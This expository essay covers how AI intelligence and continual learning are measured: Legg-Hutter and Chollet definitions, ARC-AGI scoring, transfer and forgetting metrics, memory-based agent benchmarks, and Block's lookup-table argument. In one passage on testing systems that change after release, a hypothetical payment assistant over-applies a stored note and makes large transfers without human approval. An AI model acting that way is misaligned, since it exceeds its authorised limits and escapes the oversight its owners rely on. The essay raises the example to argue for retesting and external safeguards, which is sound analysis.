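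In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and numerical rewards, so a card game, a maze and a simulated stock market all qualify. The intelligence of an agent *π* is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

The sum covers every environment *μ* that a computer program could simulate. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K*(*μ*) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program. Without this kind of weighting, the sum over infinitely many environments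 could be infinite.

An agent that knows nothing about an environment usually loses reward while it works out the rules. Quick learners therefore tend to score higher, but how much higher depends on how long the environment lasts. Suppose, to simplify the card game, that both systems earn nothing while practising and the maximum reward afterwards. Over 1,000 rounds, the quick learner earns 98% of the possible reward and the slow learner earns nothing. Over a million rounds, the quick learner earns 99.998% and the slow learner 99%. An agent programmed with the winning strategy would earn 100% in both cases without learning anything, which is a good reason to class this as a definition about doing.

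Nobody can calculate the score exactly. There are infinitely many environments to test, and the weights are a deeper problem. To be sure that a 500-bit program is the shortest one for an environment, a tester would have to know what every shorter program does. Some of those programs may run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify which programs will eventually stop. The weights also depend on the programming language, which can make a big difference for simple environments.

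A tester could approximate the score by generating short programs at random, using each as an environment, and stopping after a fixed number of steps. But most of these environments would be meaningless to people, and success in them might be a poor predictor of success at any task that matters. Legg and Hutter, quoted by Goldfeder and colleagues, acknowledged that "various practical challenges" stood between the definition and an effective intelligence test.

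### Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defines intelligence as *skill-acquisition efficiency*. This is how much new skill a system gains for the knowledge it starts with and the experience it receives, allowing for how unfamiliar the task is. In simplified form, his formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

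The full version also averages over the different courses of training that could bring the system to the required skill. The *scope* is the set of tasks in the average, such as all the card games an adult could learn, and the value term allows some tasks to count more than others. *Priors* are the relevant knowledge the system starts with. *Experience* is the relevant information it receives while learning, excluding what it already knows. *Generalisation difficulty* is how far the final test goes beyond the practice. It is 0 if the best solution for the practice situations also solves the test, and close to 1 if that solution is almost no help.

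Chollet expresses priors and experience relative to the amount of information in the shortest program that performs the task well enough. Suppose the card game has a value of 1 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and both systems have priors of 0.2. If the quick learner's experience is 0.2 and the slow learner's is 0.8, their results are 0.5/(0.2 + 0.2) = 1.25 and 0.5/(0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5. The slow learner's experience is only four times as large, although it played 10,000 rounds and the quick learner played 20, because most of its rounds contained little relevant information that was new to it. If the quick learner had trained on many similar games beforehand, its priors might be 0.9 and its experience 0.1. Its result would then also be 0.5, even though it needed only 20 rounds.

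These quantities refer to shortest programs, so, like Legg and Hutter's weights, they can't be computed exactly. Testers can still estimate or control some of them.

| Part of the formula | What a tester can do |
|---|---|
| Scope | State the range of tasks and sample from it |
| Experience during the test | Count examples, instructions, attempts and actions |
| Priors | Choose tasks that need little specialised knowledge |
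| Generalisation difficulty | Keep the test tasks private and make them unlike published ones |

Priors are the hardest part to estimate for a language model, because they include everything it learned from its training data. That data may include millions of descriptions of games, and developers rarely publish all of it. Adults also have priors, from inborn abilities and decades of experience. Comparisons between people and models are therefore fairest on tasks that need only knowledge they both have.

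### The ARC puzzles

Chollet published a set of puzzles with his 2019 paper to put the definition into practice. They are now called ARC-AGI-1, after the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, describes the series in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), its paper on the third version. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. In every pair, the same hidden rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The test taker has to find the rule and apply it to a new input.

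In one of the public puzzles, each input is a 3-by-3 grid of coloured and black cells, and each output is a 9-by-9 grid. The rule is to divide the large grid into nine 3-by-3 blocks, one for each cell of the small grid, then copy the whole small grid into every block whose cell is coloured and leave the other blocks black. An input with an X, made of the four corners and the centre, therefore produces five small Xs arranged in a large X.

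Solving these puzzles takes no vocabulary or specialised knowledge, only *Core Knowledge*, the basic understanding of things like objects and space that people have from early childhood. This limits the priors a test taker needs, and the small number of examples limits their experience. Every puzzle has its own rule, and official scoring uses puzzles that developers can't see, so memorised answers are little help.

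The winning program in the first public competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles without much learning. It searched by brute force through combinations of operations that its programmers had written by hand. By Chollet's definition, much of the credit belongs to the programmers, because they supplied the relevant priors. In 2024, *test-time training* raised the best competition score to 53.5%. With this method, a system adjusts its weights on the examples in a new puzzle before answering it.

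Language models that answered immediately did badly on ARC-AGI-1 however much text they had trained on. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering, were the first to make real progress. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format, but its rules are harder and often involve several steps. People need about 300 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1.

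By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the first version of ARC-AGI and 90.4% on the second, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of that year's ARC-AGI-2 competition reached 91.25% on private puzzles, and that a model with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. Large language models have thousands of times as many weights, so a good part of the skill evidently doesn't depend on their vast general knowledge.

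### Games without instructions

Everything needed to solve an ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2 puzzle is visible from the start. Someone in an unfamiliar situation usually has to find the relevant information first and may not know what the goal is. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, therefore consists of games.

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can use up to five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so it has to discover what the controls do and what completes a level. One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols, and the player must learn their behaviour by moving among them. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes are no advantage. The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine rules the player has already met.

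The designers allowed no letters, numbers, recognisable pictures or cultural conventions, such as green for "go". They also ran programs that chose actions at random, to exclude levels a player could complete by luck. These programs could not beat any level after the first in a million steps. Twenty-five of the 135 games are public. The other 110 are harder and have mostly different rules.

The designers also had a practical test for whether two games were different enough, which resembles Chollet's use of shortest programs. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. This test catches only near-duplicates. If each separate solution had 1,000 lines and a joint solution had 1,200, the second game would add only 200 lines, but the pair would still pass because 1,200 is only 40% less than 2,000.

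### Working out a score

ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on *action efficiency*, meaning how few actions an agent needs to complete each level compared with people who are also seeing the game for the first time. An action is anything that affects the game, such as a key press or a click. Thinking, running calculations and using tools don't count.

Ten members of the public tried each game. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among those who completed it. If the baseline is *h* and the agent takes *a* actions, the level score is

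min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²)

Because of the square, an agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%. The 1.15 limits the credit for beating the baseline, in case the agent finds an unintended shortcut. (The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* squares the 1.15 as well, but the paper's text gives 115% as the maximum. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on a harness for these games, gives the official scorer's formula with the limit applied after squaring.) An unfinished level scores zero. A level's weight is its number, so later levels count more.

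Suppose an agent completes four of the five levels in a game:

| Level and weight | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 50 | Not finished | 0 |

The game score is the weighted average:

(1 × 1.15 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.64 + 5 × 0) / 15 ≈ 43%

If the agent had also completed the fifth level in 50 actions, it would have scored about 76%. A game score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so an agent that completes only the first four levels can score at most 10/15, or 67%. The overall score is the average across games. To save money, ARC Prize stops an agent that has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level, so an agent scores either zero or at least 4% on each level.

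The statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that people completed every game, which doesn't imply that a typical person would score 100%. The baseline leaves out people who failed to complete a level, and in the paper's example of how to find the median, only four or five of ten players succeed. An agent that scored 100% would therefore have done better than many of the people tested.

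### Scores on the standard harness

ARC Prize compares models from different companies on what it now calls its Standard harness. This gives the model a very short prompt and no tools, and carries forward whatever notes the model decides to keep. The best scores on games that developers can't see have risen very quickly:

| Month in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
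| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

The March score reflects a later, less strict scoring rule. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that the original rule used the second-best of the ten players as the baseline and gave no extra credit for beating it. Under that rule, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest with 0.37%, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.25%. The December score comes second-hand from Faisal, who also gives 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 49.8% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

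Different kinds of play can produce the same score. An agent could score 62.7% by completing every level with about 26% more actions than people need, since (1/1.26)² is about 0.63. It could also play as efficiently as people on some levels and fail to complete the rest. Astra's score is probably closer to the second case, because ARC Prize observes that the best models generally play about as efficiently as people once they have learned how a game works. If so, an employer would see a system that learned some unfamiliar tasks very well and others not at all, rather than one that learned every task slightly slowly.

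Astra's notes give some idea of how it learned. In the game s5i5, it invented a shorthand for the lengths of coloured mechanisms and the positions of the controls that changed those lengths, and it wrote an ordered plan for extending some mechanisms and shortening others. Astra scored 99.9% on a different harness, which also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves.

Even on the Standard harness, the result depends on how much the model reasons before each move. Astra scored 62.7% at the highest reasoning setting, 17.5% at the low setting, and 35.2% with reasoning switched off, so more reasoning doesn't always help. A claim about how efficiently a model learns should therefore include both the harness and the reasoning setting.

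### What action efficiency leaves out

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the previous year's competition, equates action efficiency with learning efficiency. But action efficiency measures only the learning that happens during the game, because actions are counted from the first move. A model that had practised on a million similar games would need fewer actions, and the score formula would not correct for that. In Chollet's formula, the earlier practice would increase the model's priors and lower its result. The benchmark can only try to keep the priors small by making its games unfamiliar.

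The measure also leaves out the cost of computation. Running Astra at the highest setting on the 55 private games used for this test cost $26,098, or about $475 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 per session, or about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game completed. Leaving out cost makes sense when measuring how much experience a learner needs, but less sense for an employer, who may find it cheaper to let a person make a few more mistakes.

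The early scores may also have been low because the models had difficulty interpreting the grids. *DiG-bench* (2026), a benchmark of discovery in games, includes an experiment with five public ARC-AGI-3 games remade as short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level, averaging 29 steps per level, compared with 47 for people. A preview of the same model had scored 0.37% on the private grid games.

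The contrast is weaker than it looks. The public games are easier than the private ones, and the text versions couldn't reproduce rules that were essentially spatial. Reading a game as strings of characters also probably puts people at a disadvantage. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that perception didn't hold the models back, because a model given a hand-built strategy could play some of the games very well in the original format. But such a strategy may also direct the model to the relevant parts of the picture, so this result doesn't fully rule out perception as the obstacle. Still, the text games show that a score near zero on one kind of unfamiliar task is poor evidence that a model can't learn from experience at all.

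### Speed of adaptation to useful tasks

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace the goal of AGI with *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (SAI), the ability to learn to outperform humans at any task they can do and to learn useful tasks they can't. They measure it by how quickly a system adapts.

Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is close to Chollet's, but they disagree with him about using people as the standard. They think human-level tests encourage researchers to aim too low and to concentrate on tasks that happen to suit people, although human performance is a useful reference point while systems still fall short of it.

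Speed and efficiency can rank the same learners differently. Suppose the quick learner in the card game plays its 20 rounds against people, at 15 minutes each, and takes five hours. The slow learner plays its 10,000 rounds in a simulation at three per second and finishes in less than an hour, so it adapts in less time despite needing 500 times as many rounds. Time may matter more for a task that can be simulated accurately, such as routing parcels through a warehouse, but the number of attempts matters more when every attempt affects a patient or a customer. Goldfeder and colleagues mention both speed and efficiency "under realistic resource constraints", so a test based on their idea would have to specify which resource is scarce.

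They also don't specify what makes a task useful. The standard could be economic value or social agreement, and they say their argument doesn't depend on the choice. But the choice can change the results of a test. If usefulness means present market value, a system that quickly learns accounting software may beat one that quickly learns to identify rare diseases. The ranking could reverse if usefulness were measured by lives saved.

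It can also be hard to decide whose learning to time. Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialized systems to perform best, and think the same AI should not both predict protein structures and fold laundry. If a new task requires a new specialist, engineers may have to select the data and design the training. The measured time would then partly reflect how quickly the engineers learned about the task. To show that the system itself adapts, a test would have to exclude their help or measure it separately.

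### Whether human intelligence is general

Goldfeder and colleagues prefer the word "adaptable" because they think human intelligence isn't general. They write that people call it general either because an educated adult can do many things or because people can specialise in anything from medicine to plumbing. They consider both reasons circular, since each uses human activities as the standard of generality and then finds that humans meet it. Evolution made people good at what survival required, such as walking over rough ground, but left them bad at chess by a computer's standards and unable to navigate by echolocation as some animals do.

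Hassabis first objected that this confuses general with universal intelligence when he replied to a similar argument from Yann LeCun. Universal intelligence, which Legg and Hutter's formula measures, is the ability to do well across all computable environments. Hassabis claims only that the brain is like a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that could in principle learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that they haven't confused the two, because real people have limited time and memory and so have neither ability.

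People and machines can cope with only a tiny fraction of possible problems. For example, a rule might assign "yes" or "no" to every combination of 100 yes-or-no facts. If the rule has no pattern, the only way to know it is to store a table with about 10³⁰ entries, which no brain or computer can do. Nearly all rules of this kind have no useful pattern. If general intelligence required mastering most of them, no physical system could have it, and the term would not distinguish a person from a calculator.

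Goldfeder and colleagues make a related argument from the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no learning method is better than any other when performance is averaged equally over all possible problems. Legg and Hutter's measure, however, gives far more weight to environments with short descriptions than to environments without any pattern, so one agent can score much higher than another. The theorem therefore doesn't make their measure pointless, though limited resources do prevent any real agent from doing well in every environment.

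The most important part of Hassabis's reply for testing is the condition "given enough time, memory, and data", as Goldfeder and colleagues paraphrase it. A learner that needed a billion rounds to master each new card game could still be general in this sense, but an efficiency test like ARC-AGI-3 would give it a score of zero. No finite test could show that a system will never learn something, so a test of technical AGI has to limit practice and time, and its result applies only within those limits.

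The dispute also affects which tasks belong in the test. If the goal is to match human learning, testers can use tasks that people can learn, and compare systems with people who have had the same amount of practice. To test for SAI, they would also need useful tasks that people do very badly, such as predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. Human performance isn't a useful baseline for those tasks, so testers would have to compare systems with each other, or measure how long each takes to become accurate enough for a chemist to use. They would also have to remove the 115% limit from a score like ARC-AGI-3's, because an agent that learns a level in 10% as many actions as a human currently gets no more credit than one that needs 90% as many.

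Even if Goldfeder and colleagues are right about people, a system could still reasonably be called technical AGI. The case would be strong if it learned unfamiliar games, trades and sciences about as efficiently as an adult, even if it never became good at predicting protein shapes. It would be much weaker for a system that learned protein chemistry in an afternoon but could not pick up a simple card game.

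## Measuring whether learning lasts and transfers

A player who completes a game in ARC-AGI-3 has learned something unfamiliar, but the score doesn't measure whether that learning lasts or transfers. A tester could bring the player back a week later to see whether it still knows the rules, or give it a different game with similar mechanisms to see whether it learns that one faster. The transfer test bears directly on the definition of technical AGI, which requires learning that carries over to new challenges. The retention test matters for any claim that a system learns after release.

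### Transfer and forgetting

*Transfer* is the change in performance or learning speed on one task that comes from having learned another. Suppose a learner needs 100 examples to reach a set standard at task B, reading Portuguese invoices. An identical copy first learns task A, reading Spanish invoices, and then needs only 40 examples of B. The saving is

(examples for B alone − examples for B after A) / (examples for B alone) = (100 − 40)/100 = 60%

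If the copy had needed 130 examples, the saving would be −30%. This is negative transfer, which can happen when habits learned on A interfere with learning B.

The copy also had to learn A. If that took 80 examples, it needed 120 in total, so learning Spanish invoices only to help with Portuguese ones would have been a waste. It would be worthwhile if the Spanish work were useful in itself, or if it also saved 60 examples on Italian invoices.

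Some of the saving may have little to do with Spanish, because the copy also learned how to format its answers. To check this, a tester can give a third copy the same amount of practice on an unrelated task, such as sorting photographs. If that copy needs 85 examples of B, general practice accounts for 15 of the 60 examples saved, and the Spanish invoices account for the other 45.

*Forgetting* is how much worse the learner does at A after learning B:

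forgetting = score on A just after learning it − score on A after learning B

Suppose training raised the learner's score on Spanish invoices from 50% to 90%, and the score fell to 72% after it learned Portuguese. It lost 18 points, or 45% of the 40 it gained. The retest needs new Spanish invoices, since the learner may have memorised the old ones. Unlike a person, a program doesn't forget while it is switched off, so how much it forgets depends on the work it does between the two tests.

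For a longer series of tasks, *CRL-VLA* (2026), a paper on robots that learn one task after another, gives the standard formula for *backward transfer*, the effect of later learning on earlier tasks:

BWT = Σ (*R*(*T*, *i*) − *R*(*i*, *i*)) / (*T* − 1)

*T* is the number of tasks, and *R*(*j*, *i*) is the success rate on task *i* after learning task *j*. The sum covers every task except the last. Suppose the invoice reader then learns Italian, which leaves its Spanish score at 72% and raises its Portuguese score from 80% to 84%. Backward transfer is then (−18 + 4)/2 = −7 points. A firm with mostly Spanish suppliers would care more about the 18-point drop in Spanish than about the average, so testers should also report the change for each task.

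### Context, notes and weights

A deployed language model can seem to learn in three ways. Suppose a user tells an assistant that the firm's financial year starts on 9 May, and from then on the assistant gets the quarters right. The correction may still be in the *context*, the text the model receives as input. The harness may have saved the correction in a file and put it back into the context later. Or the developer may have changed the model's weights by training it on the correction.

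*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional assignments, describes these possibilities with one equation:

(*θ*ₙ₊₁, *s*ₙ₊₁) = *U*(*θ*ₙ, *s*ₙ, *e*ₙ)

Here *θ* stands for the weights, *s* for everything the harness keeps outside them, and *e* for the new experience. *U* is the procedure that turns the experience into changes. If the weights are fixed, all the learning must happen in *s*.

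The context keeps the exact wording of what happened in the current session. It disappears when the session ends, and in a long session the harness may shorten the older parts to make room. Notes survive the session, and a person can read and correct them. But they contain only what a person or the system chose to record, and they help only if the harness finds them at the right moment. It is easy to write down when the financial year starts, but much harder to write down how to tell which clients' complaints are serious.

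Changed weights can hold skills that are hard to put into words, and the model can use them without looking anything up. But the same weights support everything else the model can do, so new training can overwrite old knowledge. Researchers described this problem in neural networks in 1989, and they call it *catastrophic forgetting* when the loss is severe. A common remedy is *replay*, which mixes stored examples of earlier tasks into later training. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that pretrained robot models forgot less than expected in experiments with replay, which included a comparison with a model trained from scratch. Forgetting may therefore be milder for large pretrained models than the older research suggests, at least when replay is available.

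A tester can find out where the assistant stored the correction by changing what it has access to:

| Where the learning is | Same session | New session with notes | New session without notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
| Notes | Correct | Correct | Wrong |
| Weights | Correct | Correct | Correct |

The fact should be arbitrary, like 9 May, because the assistant might guess a common date like 1 April or 1 January. A test of notes should also include a session with notes from an unrelated job, in case any extra text makes the assistant more careful. A test of weights should include older tasks, to check what the new training has overwritten. Test-time training, which ARC competitors use, changes the weights, but the learning lasts only if the system keeps the change after the puzzle.

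### Scoring abilities separately

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists ten abilities in which an AGI must match a well-educated adult. Two of them are storing long-term memories and retrieving them. Each ability counts for up to 10% of the total score. The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results.

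| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

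The total rose by 30 points without any progress in storing long-term memories. Tests of that ability include recalling the name of someone the system met yesterday, summarising a film from last weekend, and formatting a balance sheet to a standard agreed earlier in the week. Both models are old, so their scores don't show what systems could do in late 2026.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't accept a very long context as a substitute for long-term memory. They call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that long contexts take a lot of compute and fail when a task needs information accumulated over days or weeks. They object similarly to searching stored documents, which they say hides the lack of a memory that grows with experience. They suggest a module that continually adjusts the model's weights instead.

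But a system could pass some of their tests, such as recalling a grocery list, by using saved notes, and a user who wants the list wouldn't care how the system remembered it. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, would give the system credit. Their framework, from Google DeepMind, covers what a system can accomplish and leaves open how it does so. They want to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, though they acknowledge that a system that looks up a historical date online shows that it can search, not that it remembers. People in the comparison group should at least have the same tools.

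The framework has ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech and actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions, such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Learning itself has six kinds:

- concept formation, or working out what the members of a category have in common
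- associative learning, or noticing which things occur together
- reinforcement learning, from rewards and punishments
- observational learning, from watching others
- procedural learning, from practising a skill
- language learning, which includes programming languages.

An assistant can fail to learn a correction at all, or it can apply the correction for a week, then forget it and repeat the old mistake. But Burnell and colleagues count forgetting as a useful part of memory, because a system should be able to discard wrong or outdated information.

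The proposed human baseline is a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They would do the same tasks as the system under the same conditions, and the system's score for each faculty would be the percentage of them it outperforms. Scoring above the median in all ten faculties is a demanding standard. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would meet it. Human abilities tend to go together, so the real proportion would be higher, but a system could miss this standard and still be more capable overall than many adults.

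Burnell and colleagues illustrate the framework with three hypothetical systems and include no results for real ones. They say existing benchmarks have large gaps in several areas, including learning.

### Averages that hide a missing ability

Because Hendrycks and colleagues give each of their ten abilities the same weight, a system that can't store any long-term memories could still score 90%. They point this out, compare the result to amnesia, and recommend reporting all ten scores along with the total.

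Another solution would be to use a total that falls sharply when one ability is missing. The geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is zero if any score is zero. But GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get zero, which would hide the large improvement between them. The harmonic mean that Imas and colleagues use for minimal AGI has the same problem.

For a particular claim, it's more useful to set a minimum score for each ability the claim depends on. A system that translates single documents may not need long-term memory if each job comes with its own glossary. A system doing an account manager's job does need it, so a high score in mathematics shouldn't make up for a zero in long-term memory.

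### Comparing agents with and without their past

Several experiments from 2026 directly test whether language-model agents benefit from experience. The basic method is to run an agent on the same series of tasks twice, once keeping its history and once starting afresh on each task. A strong model may do well in both runs without learning anything, so the difference between the two scores is better evidence of learning than either score alone.

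*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) used this method in six domains. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and some prices are in cents while others are in dollars. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through, the table names and formats change, so the agent also has to discard some of what it has learned.

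The main measure is the share of the possible improvement that experience produces:

gain = (average with history − average without) / (maximum − average without)

If an agent averages 0.4 without its history and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, the gain is 25%. The best agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context, had a gain of 25.4%. The same model had a gain of 18.2% when it kept a notepad instead.

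Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping everything in the context works better than dedicated memory systems, although GPT-5.4 gained about 20% with either full context or a memory program called Mem0. Another memory system, ACE, cost more than three times as much as full context with the same model and produced less than half the gain. Agents also tended to keep early, incorrect beliefs after feedback contradicted them. None of the systems changed their weights, so the experiment can't show whether that would have worked better.

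*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to machine-learning research, with tasks that included forecasting traffic and finding the equation behind a set of measurements. Five agents, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, usually had 30 minutes per task. After a quarter of that time, agents with their history led agents without it by an average of 24.0 points on a 100-point scale. At the deadline the average lead was 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents still did better with their history.

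Experience therefore made the agents faster without reliably improving their final results. Part of the early lead comes from the scoring, because an agent has zero points until it submits a working solution, and Kimi K3 submitted its first one 9.2 minutes sooner when it kept its history. That speed would help an employer who needs a decent forecast quickly much more than a scientist who wants the best possible one. Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison only for GPT-5.6 Sol, so small differences for the other agents may be due to chance.

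They also gave agents written lessons from earlier tasks, shuffled lessons, or no lessons. Relevant lessons changed how the agents started and what they tried, but again did not consistently improve the final results.

*Continual Learning Exam* uses tasks closer to office work. It has 120 tasks, each a series of five assignments from the same job. In one task, an engineer compares two versions of a processor design, diagnoses a bug, patches it, prepares the design for security approval and writes a notice for customers. The agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next. The best agent, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 42.2% of the 600 assignments with one attempt at each, and 47.7% when it received feedback after a failure and could try again.

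An agent with no memory of earlier assignments could also benefit from feedback and a second attempt, so the rise of 5.5 points doesn't measure lasting learning. The paper acknowledges that isolating what agents retain would require a separate comparison with agents that start each task afresh. The 47.7% doesn't measure forgetting either, because an agent that fails the first assignment automatically fails the other four. With two attempts, Opus 5 passed the second assignment in 66% of the tasks where it had passed the first, and the fifth in 70% of those where it had passed the fourth. The later assignments were apparently no harder for it, although the tasks it was still working on by then may have been the easier ones.

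### When experience gets in the way

*PATH-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures forgetting by repeatedly testing an agent on the same probe task. The agent attempts the probe once with no experience and again after five helpful tasks. It then works through 100 other tasks, with the probe reappearing every 6 to 12 tasks. The researchers identified helpful tasks by showing each candidate to three language models as an example and checking whether the models did better or worse on the probe. They compared eight memory systems, all using the same model with fixed weights.

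When most of the 100 tasks were unhelpful, the system HippoRAG-v2 had the best transfer in programming, with later probe scores averaging 7.0 points above its first attempt. But it also had 16.2 points of forgetting, compared with 7.9 for another system, AutoSkill.

These results are compatible because the two measures use different baselines. Transfer compares later scores with the first attempt, while forgetting compares them with the second and counts only the losses. HippoRAG-v2 lost 16.2 points and gained 6.0, for a net loss of about 10. Since it still finished 7 points above its first attempt, the helpful tasks must have raised its score by about 17. The same calculation for AutoSkill gives an initial rise of about 7 points, nearly all of which it kept. Both systems therefore finished about equally far above their first attempts, although HippoRAG-v2 had forgotten twice as much.

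Five of the eight systems scored lower than on their second attempt even when most of the later tasks were helpful. Task order also mattered. In a preliminary experiment with four systems, Yang and colleagues put the same 50 tasks in two orders, and the system with the best average score in one order had the worst in the other. A test of continual learning should therefore use several orders.

Lessons can also interfere with unrelated work. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that an instruction an agent learned from one family of code repairs could hurt it on others. Retrieving instructions only for the family they came from raised the average score from 0.713 to 0.816. Across 27 series in random order, this method beat a single shared memory by 0.063 and an agent that never updated its memory by 0.055, so using the shared memory was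 slightly worse than never updating the memory at all.

### Testing a system that changes after release

A safety test result applies to the system as it was when tested. Suppose an assistant that handles a firm's payments must ask a person before making any unusual transfer, and it does so in all 299 randomly chosen test cases. The testers can be 95% confident that it would fail in less than about 1% of such cases. Then a manager tells it to stop asking about small refunds. It saves the instruction as a note, applies it too broadly, and starts making large transfers without asking. The test result no longer describes how the assistant behaves, even though nobody has attacked or retrained it.

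The experiments by Yang, Cheng and their colleagues measured success at tasks, so they don't show how often agents lose safe habits in this way. But they do show that stored lessons can change an agent's behaviour on other tasks while its weights stay the same. If an agent's memory has changed since its safety tests, an assurance that the model is unchanged is therefore not enough to show that the results still apply.

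Learning can also give a system abilities it didn't have during testing, for example if it works out how to use the firm's administrative software. Burnell and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do, such as how willing it is to take risks. Testers would need to check both again after the system has learned.

How to test a system that learns depends on where it stores what it learns. Changes in the context end with the session, so testers can cover them by including very long sessions. Notes are easy to inspect and delete, but each customer's copy collects its own. If 1,000 firms use the same assistant, there are soon 1,000 slightly different systems, and the developer can't test them all by hand. Before release, the developer could test copies with simulated histories, including a year of ordinary corrections and some deliberately misleading ones. New weights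 are harder to inspect, so the safest policy is to treat them as a new version that has to pass all the tests again.

Retesting also limits how long a bad lesson can do damage. An assistant that makes 200 transfers a day and is tested weekly could make 1,400 before anyone notices the problem. The firm can test more often, or run a short set of tests whenever the notes change. For the most serious risks, it can put the rule outside the part that learns, so that the bank's software blocks any large transfer that a person hasn't approved, whatever is in the assistant's notes. The firm can also save a copy of the last state that passed and return to it after a failure, though this also erases the useful lessons learned since then.

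When a system is tested repeatedly, its memory must not store the tests, or the system may pass a later test by remembering an earlier one. Yang and colleagues dealt with this by letting only the tasks between tests update the agent's memory. A firm could do the same by testing a temporary copy of its AI assistant and deleting the copy afterwards.

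## Checking whether a good score came from general learning

A remembered answer can look exactly like one a system has just worked out, which is a problem for any score presented as evidence of technical AGI. The system may have learned something new during the test, or its developers may have prepared it for the questions, deliberately or by accident.

### Block's table of conversations

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme case of preparation, a machine that holds typed conversations by looking them up. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour. Each time a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types the next line. It would sound as sensible as a person for the hour, but Block argued that it has no intelligence of its own, because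 the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

Block used the machine to defend *psychologism*, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could respond identically to anything anyone might type, even though only one is intelligent. If he is right, no test score can strictly prove that a system has technical AGI. The argument doesn't affect functional AGI, since a firm could use Block's machine to answer customers' letters without caring how it worked.

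*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processes, shows this. A judge might ask about that morning's news, which the programmers couldn't have known. Both positions give a tester a reason to ask about things nobody could have prepared for.

In practice, nobody could build the machine. If the judge makes 30 remarks, and each could be any of 1,000 sensible ones, the table needs replies for 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, conversations. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But a table for a *known* test can be tiny. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are deterministic (the same moves always have the same results), so a short list of key presses can complete a level the developers have already seen. Nobody could write such a list for every game that someone might design next year, so success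 on new tasks is good evidence, though not logical proof, that a system isn't relying on stored answers.

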